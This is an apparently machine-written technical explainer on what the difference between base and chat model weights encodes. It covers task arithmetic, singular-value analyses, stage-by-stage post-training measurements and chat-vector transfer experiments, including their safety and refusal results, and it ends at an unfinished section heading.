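# What the Weight Difference Between Base and Chat Models Encodes

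## Two checkpoints and the difference between them

Developers of open language models often release the same network twice. The base model has learned only to predict the next piece of text in a document. The chat model, often called the "instruct" version, has the same architecture and started from the base model's weights, but was trained further to act as an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Each weight in one model has a counterpart in the other, so anyone can subtract the base weights from the chat weights to get the weight difference. Some researchers reuse this difference as an "alignment vector", on the assumption that it carries the chat model's safety training. *Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds it to other models, and *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses it to constrain later fine-tuning.

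Whether the difference is suitable for that use depends on what else it contains. Hsu and colleagues call it a "safety-related vector", and they also say it contains the instruction tuning that turns a text predictor into a conversational assistant. These descriptions can both be true, but the mixture is a problem for a method that needs only the safety component.

### What happens between the two checkpoints

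Post-training is all the training between the base model and the chat model. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 family is a good example because the institute published the data and the intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) along with the final models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of general text. The model was then trained on 100 billion more in "midtraining", a stage weighted towards maths, code and question answering, and finally on long documents. Three stages of post-training follow.

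In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example dialogues, with special template tokens marking where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The objective is still next-token prediction, usually scored only on the assistant's replies. Preference training comes next. Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes prompts with a better and a worse reply and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Many of the better replies came from the large model Qwen3 32B, and their worse counterparts from the small model Qwen3 0.6B. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates its own answers and a program rewards those that pass a check, such as whether a maths result is correct or code runs.

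Safety examples are a small share of this data. The SFT data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the family's chat model, contain about 2.15 million prompts. About 110,000 of these, or one in twenty, come from safety datasets, compared with some 329,000 for coding, 302,000 from real user conversations, 270,000 for maths and 228,000 for software tool use. In the preference data, the safety share is about one in ten, or 27,000 of 260,000. Ettinger and colleagues list general chat, maths and code for the reinforcement learning stage.

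*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, keeps general instruction examples in its safety fine-tuning data because the safety examples pair short task requests almost only with refusals. A model trained on those alone could easily learn to refuse short requests, which is one way models come to over-refuse, or decline harmless requests that only resemble harmful ones. So developers train refusal and helpfulness together, on the same weights, and much of what they want the model to learn is which requests to refuse and which to help with.

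Post-training also has unintended effects. Larger models write longer replies, and so do the models that automated judges prefer, so training on preference data tends to make replies longer as well as better. Ettinger and colleagues countered this in their chat data by limiting the difference in length between the two replies in each pair to 100 tokens. Any tendency toward longer replies that remains after such filtering is also encoded in the weights.

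Newer recipes add even more training between the two checkpoints. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, has eight stages: SFT, then separate reinforcement learning stages for reasoning, coding and instruction following, then three stages of agent training with tools, and finally reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for open-ended quality. General agent tasks alone make up 39.6% of its SFT examples. The weight difference for such a model therefore encodes much more than conversational style and refusals.

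### The definition, and what it leaves out

Write θ for the complete list of a model's weights. The weight difference is

τ = θ_chat − θ_base,

taken entry by entry, so a model with seven billion weights has a τ with seven billion entries. For a single weight matrix W inside the network, the corresponding piece is V = W_chat − W_base. Adding τ back to the base model gives the chat model exactly. This is why Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, can state that the difference fully reflects the effects of post-training. The statement holds by construction. Every change that post-training made is in τ, wanted or unwanted, and the subtraction attaches no labels.

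τ contains only what changed between the two checkpoints, and this matters more than it used to because the line between base training and post-training has blurred. Olmo 3's midtraining data already include instructions and worked reasoning, to prepare the base model for post-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compares two reinforcement learning runs that differed only in their starting checkpoint, one of which had gone through an extra midtraining stage. The midtrained model produced malformed output, such as broken thinking tags, in 0.03% of its attempts, against 0.34% for the other. Some formatting skill can therefore already be in the base model, in which case the subtraction leaves it out of τ.

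The same may hold for safety. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes the alignment stage as the only point in production training where developers explicitly introduce safety. That was a fair description of common practice, but *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) moves safety training into midtraining and tests whether its effects survive a later round of SFT with no safety examples. For a model trained this way, τ would capture only part of what the chat model has learned about safety.

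A minor practical problem is that post-training sometimes adds tokens to the vocabulary, as it did for tool calls in Olmo 3 Instruct. The base model has no trained values for these tokens, so their entries in τ don't measure a change to anything the base model learned.

### Adding, negating and scaling

The idea that a weight difference can be a tool in its own right comes from task arithmetic. A task vector is any fine-tuned-minus-original difference that someone adds to or subtracts from a model to change its behaviour, and τ becomes one as soon as it is used like this. The basic operation is

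θ_new = θ + λτ,

where λ is a number chosen by the user. With λ = 1 the model takes on the whole change, with λ = 0.5 half of it, and with a negative λ it moves the opposite way, which in the original experiments made models worse at the chosen task and left the others mostly alone. Sums of several task vectors improved several tasks at once. Even analogies worked: if task A is to B as C is to D, then τ_C + τ_B − τ_A improved performance on D without any data from D. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, credits Gabriel Ilharco's group with the seminal work.

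Weight arithmetic is not guaranteed to work, because a network is not a linear function of its weights. The survey notes that addition assumes different tasks occupy roughly orthogonal sets of weight directions, so that their changes do not interfere. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) studied models that handle images and text, and identified weight disentanglement as the property that determines whether this arithmetic works. Roughly, this means each task's vector changes the model's behaviour only on that task's inputs.

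That condition is easy to picture for tasks like recognising traffic signs and recognising handwritten digits, where no image belongs to both. Format and safety are a harder case, because a harmful request to a chat model calls for both a reply in the assistant's format and a refusal. Since the two "tasks" share their inputs, the success of task arithmetic elsewhere is weak evidence that it can separate them.

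### Singular directions and low-rank updates

Most attempts to look inside τ go matrix by matrix and use the singular value decomposition. It writes any matrix V as a sum of simple pieces,

V = σ₁u₁w₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂w₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one input direction w and writes to one output direction u, with a strength σ called the singular value. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. Their squared strengths add up to the squared size of V (the sum of its squared entries), so the top ten singular directions might account for, for instance, 40% of a change. The number of non-zero pieces is the rank of the matrix.

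The decomposition can also be used to filter other weight changes. If the columns of U_k are the top k output directions of V, then P = U_kU_kᵀ projects onto those directions. For a later fine-tuning update Δ, PΔ is the part that writes to those k directions, and Δ − PΔ is the rest. If the top directions of V were a safety subspace, meaning a set of weight directions that governs safe behaviour and little else, this projection could, with little computation, keep later fine-tuning out of that subspace or restrict it to safe directions.

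The later update is very often a LoRA update. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to make fine-tuning affordable. It freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices whose product is the change:

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, with r far smaller than d or k. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the initial change is zero. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix and r = 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough in GPT-3, where the full rank is as high as 12,288. After training, the user can add BA to W₀ and run the model as before.

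A LoRA update therefore has at most r non-zero singular values, but this limit doesn't apply to the difference between a base and a chat model when post-training could change every weight.

### Three meanings of "encodes safety"

People who say that the weight difference encodes safety can mean quite different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that adding τ makes a model safer. For the model's own base, this is almost true by definition, because base plus τ is the chat model, so the claim holds whenever the chat model is safer than the base. It becomes informative when τ is added to some other model, or when λ is not 1. Even then, the claim could hold if τ mixed safety with many unrelated changes.

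A stronger, selective claim is that some part of τ affects safety and little else. Ponkshe and colleagues ask whether any subspace holds safety information without affecting performance. The test is to remove the supposed part, which should eliminate refusals of harmful requests while leaving maths and conversation unchanged. Defences that project onto τ can work for the reason their designers give only if this claim is at least approximately true.

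The reading claim is that someone could tell from the numbers in τ alone, without running the model, how safe the chat model is or which directions are responsible. This ability would be very useful to an auditor. The reading claim is logically separate from the selective claim, because τ might have a separable safety part that only behavioural tests could locate, and some overall statistic of τ might track safety even in a model where no part could be removed on its own.

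### Why the total does not show its parts

A toy case makes the difficulty with reading plain. Suppose post-training made two changes to a 2 × 2 matrix, one for answer format and one for safety:

```
   V          format       safety
[2   1]      [2   0]      [0   1]
[1   2]  =   [1   0]  +   [0   2]
```

Someone who holds only the two checkpoints sees V. But V is also the sum of these two matrices:

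```
   V          format?      safety?
[2   1]      [2   1]      [0   0]
[1   2]  =   [0   0]  +   [1   2]
```

The difference can also be split into a format part equal to the whole difference and a safety part of all zeros, which would mean training made no safety change here. Adding any matrix to the format part and subtracting it from the safety part leaves the total the same. The two parts contain eight unknown numbers, and only four sums of them are known.

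Singular value decomposition does pick out one particular split:

```
   V           σ = 3             σ = 1
[2   1]      [1.5   1.5]      [ 0.5   -0.5]
[1   2]  =   [1.5   1.5]  +   [-0.5    0.5]
```

The top piece carries 90% of the squared size of V, but it is neither the true format change nor the true safety change. Projecting either change onto the piece's output direction keeps 90% of that change, so a method that treated this direction as "the safety direction" would not distinguish the two.

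The numbers in this example were chosen to make the point. The decomposition would have recovered the two changes exactly if their input directions had been at right angles, their output directions had been too, and the changes had differed in strength. Even then, we would not have known which recovered component was which change. Subtracting the weights does not show how close real models come to this case, which is an empirical question.

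In real training, unlike in the toy, "the safety change" may not be well defined, because safety examples teach a model more than when to refuse. The obvious way to define it is to train twice, with and without the safety examples, and subtract the weights. Ettinger and colleagues ran similar experiments when choosing their data. They started from a mix of 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 examples from one category at a time. Adding safety data raised the score on AlpacaEval, which rates open-ended chat answers, from 19.0 to 33.0. Multilingual chat data raised it nearly as much, to 30.2, so the likely cause is the conversational form that both kinds of data share. In a similar experiment with the ordinary chat mix, safety data cut a coding score from 23.2 to 14.0 and an instruction-following score from 61.7 to 56.0.

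### Splitting the difference by stage

Researchers do have more than two checkpoints for some models. *Tulu 3* (2024) set out an open recipe of SFT, preference tuning and RLVR. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) built on it and released its training data and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists chains of this kind, from base through SFT and DPO to the final model, for several sizes of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. With such a chain the weight difference splits exactly:

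τ = (θ_SFT − θ_base) + (θ_DPO − θ_SFT) + (θ_chat − θ_DPO).

Unlike the splits in the toy case, this one is unique, because each piece is a subtraction of two known models. The pieces correspond to periods of training, though, and every period changed several behaviours. Ettinger and colleagues report these scores for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct (higher is better throughout):

| After stage | Safety | Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Maths (MATH) | Instruction following (IFBench) |
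|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.1 | 42.2 | 74.4 | 29.7 |
| DPO | 88.9 | 69.7 | 86.6 | 36.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 89.5 | 59.8 | 93.4 | 39.7 |

The safety score is highest after SFT, so the SFT piece of the weight difference is the natural place to look for safety. The model also first learned to answer as an assistant during SFT. In the preference stage, safety prompts were twice as common, but the safety score fell by three points while the chat score rose by 27.

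Even the SFT piece is more complicated than the chain suggests. Ettinger and colleagues started the Instruct model's SFT from the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 Think, a sibling that writes out long reasoning before it answers, rather than from the base model, because this improved the scores. Later training hid the most visible effect of the Think training, so the Instruct model gives short answers without the reasoning format, but its weight difference from the base model still includes that earlier round.

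Models also become safe at different stages of training. The 32-billion-parameter Think model scored only 64.8 on safety after SFT, although its data drew on the same safety datasets, and 68.8 after reinforcement learning. The developers then ran reinforcement learning for about three times as long on the same data. The safety score rose to 83.6, while the instruction-following score rose from 47.6 to 68.1.

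## How large the difference is and where in the network it lies

A language model stores its weights in a few hundred tensors (matrices or lists of numbers), and post-training changes almost all of them. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) compared the base and chat versions of eight open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. In Qwen2.5-7B, only 2 of the 339 tensors, both small bias vectors, were identical in the two versions. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the 291 tensors matched.

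Most of the changes are small, though. These networks are stacks of blocks. Each block contains attention matrices, which carry information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) matrices, which process each position on its own. Wang measured how much each tensor changed relative to its original size and averaged the results over the block:

relative size = ‖W_chat − W_base‖ / ‖W_base‖,

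where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The model averages run from 0.006 for Mistral 7B v0.3 to 0.156 for Llama 3.2 1B.

Wang also calculated the cosine similarity between the two versions' weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was above 0.99 in all eight models. This adds little to the first measurement, because a 10% change at right angles to the original weights still leaves a cosine of 0.995. Cosine similarity is more useful for comparing kinds of training. Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math started from the same base models as Qwen's chat models but were pretrained further on code or maths, and their cosine similarity to the base is only about 0.5 to 0.75.

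### Does heavier RLHF explain the spread?

Wang's averages for the eight models, and for three older ones, are:

| Model | Relative size of the difference |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.140 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.006 |
| Gemma 1 2B | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.049 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.045 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.015 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.052 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.045 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.110 |
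| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.156 |

Wang suggests that Llama 3.2 moved further than Mistral v0.3 because Meta used more RLHF, while Mistral relied mostly on SFT, but warns that the models also differ in architecture and data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. The developers have not disclosed their full training recipes, and nobody has varied the amount of RLHF while holding the rest fixed. Model size could also explain the difference, since the smallest Qwen2.5 model moved three to four times as far as the larger two, and both Llama 3.2 models are smaller than Llama 3.1 8B. The figures themselves are imprecise, as an appendix to the paper gives 0.016 instead of 0.006 for Mistral v0.3, and 0.122 instead of 0.156 for Llama 3.2 1B.

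Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, tested this more directly by measuring each stage separately in 12 open training chains. SFT changed the weights by between 0.006 and 0.29, so SFT alone can produce the whole range that Wang found in the eight newer models. Preference training or reinforcement learning after SFT added only 0.0003 to 0.007. In one chain, which applies ordinary RLHF to Llama 3 8B, SFT changed the weights by 0.019 and RLHF by 0.001.

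Two runs that started reinforcement learning without a separate SFT stage reached about 0.08. But for one of them, SFT from the same starting model produced a change of almost the same size and direction, so reinforcement learning itself is probably not the reason. Meta may have run RLHF for much longer than these open projects did, but its RLHF would have had to move the weights over a hundred times as far as the open Llama 3 run did to account for the Llama 3.2 figures. The amount of SFT and the size of the model seem more likely explanations.

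The stage measurements also show that the size of a weight change is a poor guide to how much behaviour changed. SFT on Xiaomi's MiMo-7B changed the weights by 0.189 and raised the average score on five maths benchmarks from 9.6 to 65.6. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the same base model changed the weights by 0.002, about a hundredth as much, but still raised the score to 49.7.

In OLMo 2 7B, the SFT change is 0.073 and the DPO change is 0.002, so the squared size of the DPO change is less than a thousandth that of the SFT change. Any ranking of the parts of τ by size would therefore mostly reflect SFT, even if preference training had changed the model's answers a great deal.

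### Singular values and rotations

The singular value decomposition can be applied to the two complete weight matrices as well as to their difference. Write the base matrix as

W_base = U S Rᵀ,

where the columns of U are the output directions, the columns of R are the input directions, and S holds the singular values on its diagonal. He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, found two regularities when they compared this with the decomposition of the post-trained matrix. The main singular values all changed by nearly the same factor α. The singular vectors changed more, but the output and input directions turned together, by almost the same rotation Q. Combining the two gives

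W_chat ≈ (UQ)(αS)(RQ)ᵀ.

He and Cao tested both parts on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. When they replaced the chat model's singular values with scaled copies of the base model's, its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, hardly changed (85.1 to 85.6), while its score on the harder MATH-500 fell from 65.5 to 61.7. When they undid the rotation on one side of each attention matrix, the model produced nonsense and scored zero. Rotating that side to match the other brought the GSM8K score back to 84.5. He and Cao conclude that the scaling acts like a temperature setting, which makes the model's probabilities more or less sharply peaked, and that the rotation encodes what the model learned.

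The second conclusion goes further than the evidence, because almost any small change to a matrix can produce this pattern. Here is a made-up example:

```
   W_base             W_chat
[1.01   0  ]       [1.01   0.01]
[0      1  ]       [0.01   1   ]
```

The change is 1% of the size of the base matrix. It moves the singular values by about 0.6%, but it rotates the left and right singular vectors together by 32 degrees. The two singular values are almost equal, so even a tiny change can rotate the singular vectors by a large angle. Large weight matrices also have many singular values close to one another.

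The example also suggests why the model collapsed. Turning only one side back by 32 degrees changes the matrix by about 55%, while the "training" changed it by only 1%. He and Cao's main comparison is with a different pretrained model, which lacks the matched rotations. A random change of the same size as post-training would have been a better control, since it would show whether the pattern depends on what the model learned.

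### Reshaping, rotation and routing

Qi and colleagues avoid comparing two sets of singular vectors by using the base model's directions as fixed coordinates. For one matrix, they calculate

P = Uᵀ V R,

where V is the weight difference. Each entry of P gives the strength of a new connection from one of the base matrix's input directions to one of its output directions. The diagonal entries strengthen or weaken connections that the base matrix already had, which Qi and colleagues call reshaping. The off-diagonal entries connect input directions to different output directions, which they call rotation. If the matrix is not square, part of V can also fall outside the base matrix's directions altogether, and they call this part routing. The squared sizes of the three parts add up to the squared size of V.

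Reshaping accounts for at most 1.1% of the squared size in all but two of the 28 changes Qi and colleagues analysed. The other two parts make up the rest, and much of the split between them follows from the shapes of the matrices. In OLMo 2 7B, the four attention matrices in each block are square and so have no routing part, while the three MLP matrices measure 4096 × 11008. A random change would put 63% of its squared size in the routing part of each MLP matrix, or 27% on average over all seven matrices. Qi and colleagues measured 26.5% for the model's SFT, so the routing share alone tells us almost nothing about what the SFT taught.

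Their ablations are more informative. They added selected parts of the difference back to the base model and ran the five maths benchmarks. In 24 of the 25 cases where training improved the score by at least a point, the model without reshaping scored within 4.3 points of the fully trained one. The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Without reshaping, its score fell from 49.2 to 28.9, and it wrote "Wait" 172 times per answer instead of 46, repeatedly changing course without finishing.

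In most of these cases, however, the reshaping part is so small that removing it should have little effect. Qi and colleagues checked this by removing random parts of the same size, and neither removal had a clear effect outside the two models with large reshaping parts. In one of those two, a Qwen3-8B model, removing reshaping lowered the score by 4.3 points and removing a random part lowered it by 15.2. In the other, the DeepSeek-trained model, removing reshaping lowered the score more than removing a random part did.

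The effects of the remaining parts do not simply add up, either:

| Maths average after SFT | Base | Rotation only | Routing only | Both | Full difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.8 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 42.1 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2 | 9.5 | 9.7 | 56.1 | 60.4 |

In the first model, two parts with no overlap each gave more than the full gain. In the second, each part alone made the model worse than the base, but together they gave most of the gain. So even if one part of τ is enough to make a model refuse harmful requests, the rest of τ might be enough too. A part that has no effect on its own might still be necessary.

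The weight difference is also spread over many of its own singular directions. Qi and colleagues measure this with stable rank, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank of the difference between the base and final chat versions of OLMo 2 7B averages 157. In a matrix with that stable rank, the strongest direction accounts for 0.6% of the sum and the top ten for at most 6.4%. Some differences are more concentrated, such as that of one Mistral SFT model, which averages about 20. Wang found a similarly broad spread in Qwen2.5. In 87 of 88 blocks, a low-rank copy of the difference accurate to within 5% took up more storage than the original block.

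### Which layers and modules change

The pattern across layers differs between models. Wang found that the change is fairly even from block to block in the Mistral and Qwen models. In Gemma 2 2B, it is largest in the middle blocks, at around 0.06, and falls to 0.022 near the end.

*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, within blocks, instruction tuning changes MLP weights more than attention weights on average, relative to their original size. The changes are especially large in the gating matrices, which control how strongly each MLP neuron responds. Sun and colleagues say that this comparison is not a causal test, and most of their work tries to provide one. They copy the weights of a single attention head or MLP neuron from the chat model into the base model, then check whether an internal signal associated with following an instruction reappears.

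MLP neurons in early layers restored this signal best, while attention heads in the middle layers mattered more for passing it on. When Sun and colleagues copied only the top 5% of heads and neurons, the base model recovered a substantial part of its ability to follow instructions.

The six instructions tested include avoiding commas, adding a title and writing in capital letters. These results therefore let us locate some of the weights that control answer format, but not those that control refusal. Even within format, neurons selected for one instruction usually worked best for that instruction, though they also worked to some extent for others.

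### How much of the difference is redundant

Individual entries of τ are tiny. *Neural Incompatibility* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) reports values within about 0.002 of zero in ordinary fine-tuning differences for Llama 2 models. Two methods from 2024 showed that most of the detail in these values is unnecessary for many tasks. DARE (drop and rescale) sets a random share p of the entries to zero and multiplies the others by 1/(1 − p), so with p = 0.9 the surviving entries become ten times as large. Each entry keeps its value on average, and the errors largely cancel because every output in the network sums over thousands of weights. BitDelta keeps only the sign of each entry and one average magnitude per matrix.

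DARE shows that a model can score about the same even after its weight difference changes greatly in size and direction. Dropping 90% of the entries and rescaling the rest produces a difference about 3.2 times as large as the original, with a cosine similarity to it of only 0.32.

The redundancy has limits. Working with Llama 3 8B Instruct, Tang and colleagues multiplied some entries of the difference by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 and rescaled the others to compensate. When they chose the entries at random or by sign, the GSM8K score stayed between 74 and 77. They also used the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the model's error. When they chose the entries by the sign of their product with the gradient, the score fell to zero for four of the six factors and never exceeded 26.8.

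Random deletion works because it is unrelated to what the entries do. Which deletions are harmful depends on the gradient, which can't be calculated from τ without running the model on data. BitDelta also lost some accuracy on GSM8K, but using four bits per entry instead of one recovered it. Heavily trained models may tolerate less removal. Qwen3-8B lost 15.2 points when random removal took away only about 15% of the squared size of its difference, though without DARE's rescaling.

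Removing almost the entire difference can leave scores on some benchmarks nearly unchanged. To save memory, Wang replaced all 32 blocks of the Mistral v0.3 chat model with the base model's blocks, keeping only the chat model's other components, such as the embeddings and the output layer. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, went from 61.1 to 61.5, while the score on ARC-Challenge, a science test, fell from 59.3 to 51.7. The base model already had most of the knowledge these tests require. None of these compression experiments measured refusals of harmful requests, so they don't show how much of τ a model can lose before it becomes less safe.

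### Testing a location against behaviour

The size, rank and location of a weight difference can suggest where to look for a behaviour, but they can't identify it. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) makes this point in an audit of two medical models, then tests behaviour. The models are MedGemma 4B, which Google developed from the Gemma 3 chat model, and HuatuoGPT-o1 7B, which started from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The paper therefore compares chat models with specialist models, but the same problem arises when comparing base and chat models.

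In the Qwen pair, MLP matrices account for 87.8% of the squared size of the difference. This is about what their share of the weights would predict, since they contain 87.4% of the weights in the matrices examined, so it is not evidence that the medical training is mainly in the MLPs.

In behavioural tests, adding the full difference in the language-model matrices reproduced 97% of the gain on medical questions in the Gemma pair and 118% in the Qwen pair. Adding only the MLP part reproduced 70% and 102%. Random sets of matrices with the same number of weights did better, averaging 81% and 112%. In the Gemma pair, random sets matched by squared size did worse, at 56%, so whether the MLP part outperforms a random set there depends on whether the sets are matched by number of weights or by squared size. In the Qwen pair, the random sets are also a weaker control than they seem, because any set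 that large must consist mostly of MLP weights.

The last test removes one part from the finished specialist. Without the MLP part, the Gemma model kept 36% of its medical gain and the Qwen model kept 29%. Without the attention part, they kept 70% and 76%. Medical training had also caused losses on selected non-medical tests. Removing the MLP part reversed 59% of these losses in the Gemma pair and 99% in the Qwen pair, compared with 28% and 39% for attention. The MLP weights matter for the medical gain but also carry many of the side effects. The audit found no part whose removal would undo the side effects and keep the gain. Ponkshe and colleagues apply the same kind of test to proposed safety subspaces.

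## Adding the difference to another model

Since adding τ to its own base model only gives back the chat model, the informative test is to add it to a different one. In the usual recipe, a developer takes an open base model and pretrains it further, for example on text in another language. The result is fluent in that language but has had no training as an assistant. Instead of paying for post-training, the developer borrows the difference between the original base and chat models:

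θ_new = θ_further + (θ_chat − θ_base).

The new model is ready to test without further training. Developers still use this method. *EstLLM* (2026), for instance, scales the difference between Llama's chat and base weights and adds it to an Estonian version of Llama that already had some instruction tuning.

### Chat vectors in Chinese and Korean

Huang and colleagues pretrained Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese and then added the Llama 2 difference, which they call a chat vector. They compared the result with the same Chinese model fine-tuned on about 80,000 prompts and answers that GPT-4 wrote, and with Llama 2's chat model after the same Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning.

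GPT-4 graded the answers to 80 general questions out of ten. For safety, GPT-3.5 judged the replies to 200 prompts in each of seven categories, two of which appear here:

| Traditional Chinese model | Answer quality | Unsafe replies, insults | Unsafe replies, crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 6.13 | 66.0% | 37.5% |
| Chat vector added | 7.03 | 13.5% | 8.0% |
| Fine-tuned, then chat vector added | 7.37 | 7.5% | 2.5% |
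| Llama 2 chat, pretrained and fine-tuned in Chinese | 6.46 | 13.0% | 14.5% |

The safety gains were large in these categories but not in all seven. On prompts about physical harm, the fine-tuned model gave unsafe replies only 1.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the model with just the chat vector.

The method also worked with other models. Chat vectors from two other assistants built on Llama 2 gave similar quality scores, 6.85 and 7.28. A Korean Llama 2 scored 6.08 with the chat vector, compared with 4.15 for a fine-tuned Korean version. Breeze, a Chinese model based on Mistral 7B, scored 7.77 with half of Mistral's chat vector added, compared with 7.34 for its official chat version.

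The chat vector also seems to add conversational skills. The Chinese fine-tuning data contained no multi-turn dialogues. In one example, the fine-tuned Llama 2 chat model failed to repeat a phrase the user had asked it to remember, while the fine-tuned model with the chat vector repeated it. The vector also preserved English ability. In a 7B version of the experiment, the model scored 1.64 in English after Chinese fine-tuning, compared with 7.04 for the model with the chat vector.

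Huang and colleagues also report that the vector did not erase knowledge, citing accuracy on a Chinese multiple-choice exam, which went from 25.9% to 26.9%. But guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model had little measurable knowledge to lose.

Continuing to pretrain the chat model itself appears to damage what the model learned in post-training, as the last row of the table suggests. *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) found the same with Llama 3. Adding the difference after pretraining instead gave scores about four points higher on average with 500 million new tokens, and five points higher with a billion.

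### Safe answers in the wrong language

The chat vector sometimes made models answer Chinese questions in English. The problem was worst in Chinese-LLaMA 13B, another Chinese adaptation that Huang and colleagues tested:

| Chinese-LLaMA 13B | Replies in Chinese, general questions | Replies in Chinese, safety prompts | Unsafe replies, insults | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chat vector | 65.0% | 20.9% | 2.5% | 7.07 |
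| Half chat vector | 100% | 99.9% | 47.5% | 4.61 |
| Fine-tuned | 100% | 100% | 5.0% | 7.58 |
| Fine-tuned, full chat vector | 66.3% | 48.1% | 2.0% | 7.86 |
| Fine-tuned, half chat vector | 100% | 100% | 1.5% | 7.89 |

With the full vector, the model was safe but replied in Chinese to only a fifth of the safety prompts. Halving the vector fixed the language, but nearly half of the replies to insult prompts became unsafe and answer quality fell sharply. Half the vector worked well on the fine-tuned model, but that model was already fairly safe, and the drop in unsafe replies from 5.0% to 1.5% is a difference of seven replies out of 200.

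English responses were more common for safety prompts than for general questions. A likely reason is that Llama 2 learned to refuse mostly from English examples, so the weight difference encodes refusing in English.

These results show that adding τ is enough to make another model refuse, but not that some part of τ is responsible for safety and little else. If post-training had made one indivisible change that caused a model to behave more like Llama 2's chat model, adding that change would also have brought refusals, better answers, memory across turns and a habit of replying in English. Halving τ can't rule this out, because it halves every entry at once.

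Some of the safety gain may also come simply from answering as an assistant. A base model continues whatever text it gets, so an offensive opening tends to lead to more offensive text. Huang and colleagues also tested such openings, using a tool that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. The Chinese base model averaged 0.16. Ordinary fine-tuning on instruction data lowered this to 0.09 and the chat vector lowered it to 0.07, so fine-tuning alone achieved most of the reduction.

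On the insult prompts, however, the fine-tuned Traditional Chinese model was still unsafe two-thirds of the time, and adding the chat vector lowered that rate. The vector must therefore contain something useful for safety that the model did not learn from the GPT-4 data, though identifying it would require comparing models that differ in fewer ways.

### Moving post-training to a newer base model

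A developer who releases a new base model normally has to repeat post-training. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, tried to avoid this by adding the Llama 3 difference to the Llama 3.1 base model. At 70 billion parameters, the result reached about 95% of the official Llama 3.1 chat model's average score. Here are four of the twelve tests:

| 70B models | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3.1 base + Llama 3 difference | Llama 3 chat | Llama 3.1 chat |
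|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 66.2 | 83.9 | 81.5 | 87.7 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 1.3 | 92.3 | 93.3 | 95.4 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 16.2 | 49.8 | 50.0 | 66.2 |
| Tool use (API-Bank) | 13.3 | 82.9 | 85.2 | 90.0 |
| Average of all twelve | – | 75.9 | 76.2 | 80.1 |

The older Llama 3 chat model also scores about 95% of the newer one's average. The transfer therefore reproduced Llama 3's post-training on a new base almost without loss, but it did not improve on the chat model Meta already had.

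Some of the gain over the base model probably comes from formatting answers correctly. The 70B base model scored 1.3 on GSM8K, while the 8B base model scored 50.0. The larger model can surely do more school maths than that, so it likely did not give its answers in a form the test could grade.

The twelve tests cover knowledge, instruction following, coding, maths, science, tool use and maths in several languages, but none measures safety. The transferred model may refuse harmful requests as reliably as the official one, but the 95% figure is not evidence that it does.

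Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, swapped the differences of the 8B models in both directions. They did not measure safety either, but their MATH scores show how much a difference can carry:

| 8B base model | With the Llama 3.0 difference | With the Llama 3.1 difference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 | 28.8 | 44.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 29.9 | 50.3 |

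The choice of weight difference mattered much more than the choice of base model. Meta's later post-training had evidently improved maths skills more, and adding its weight difference to the older base model transferred that improvement.

### Reasoning as a transferred skill

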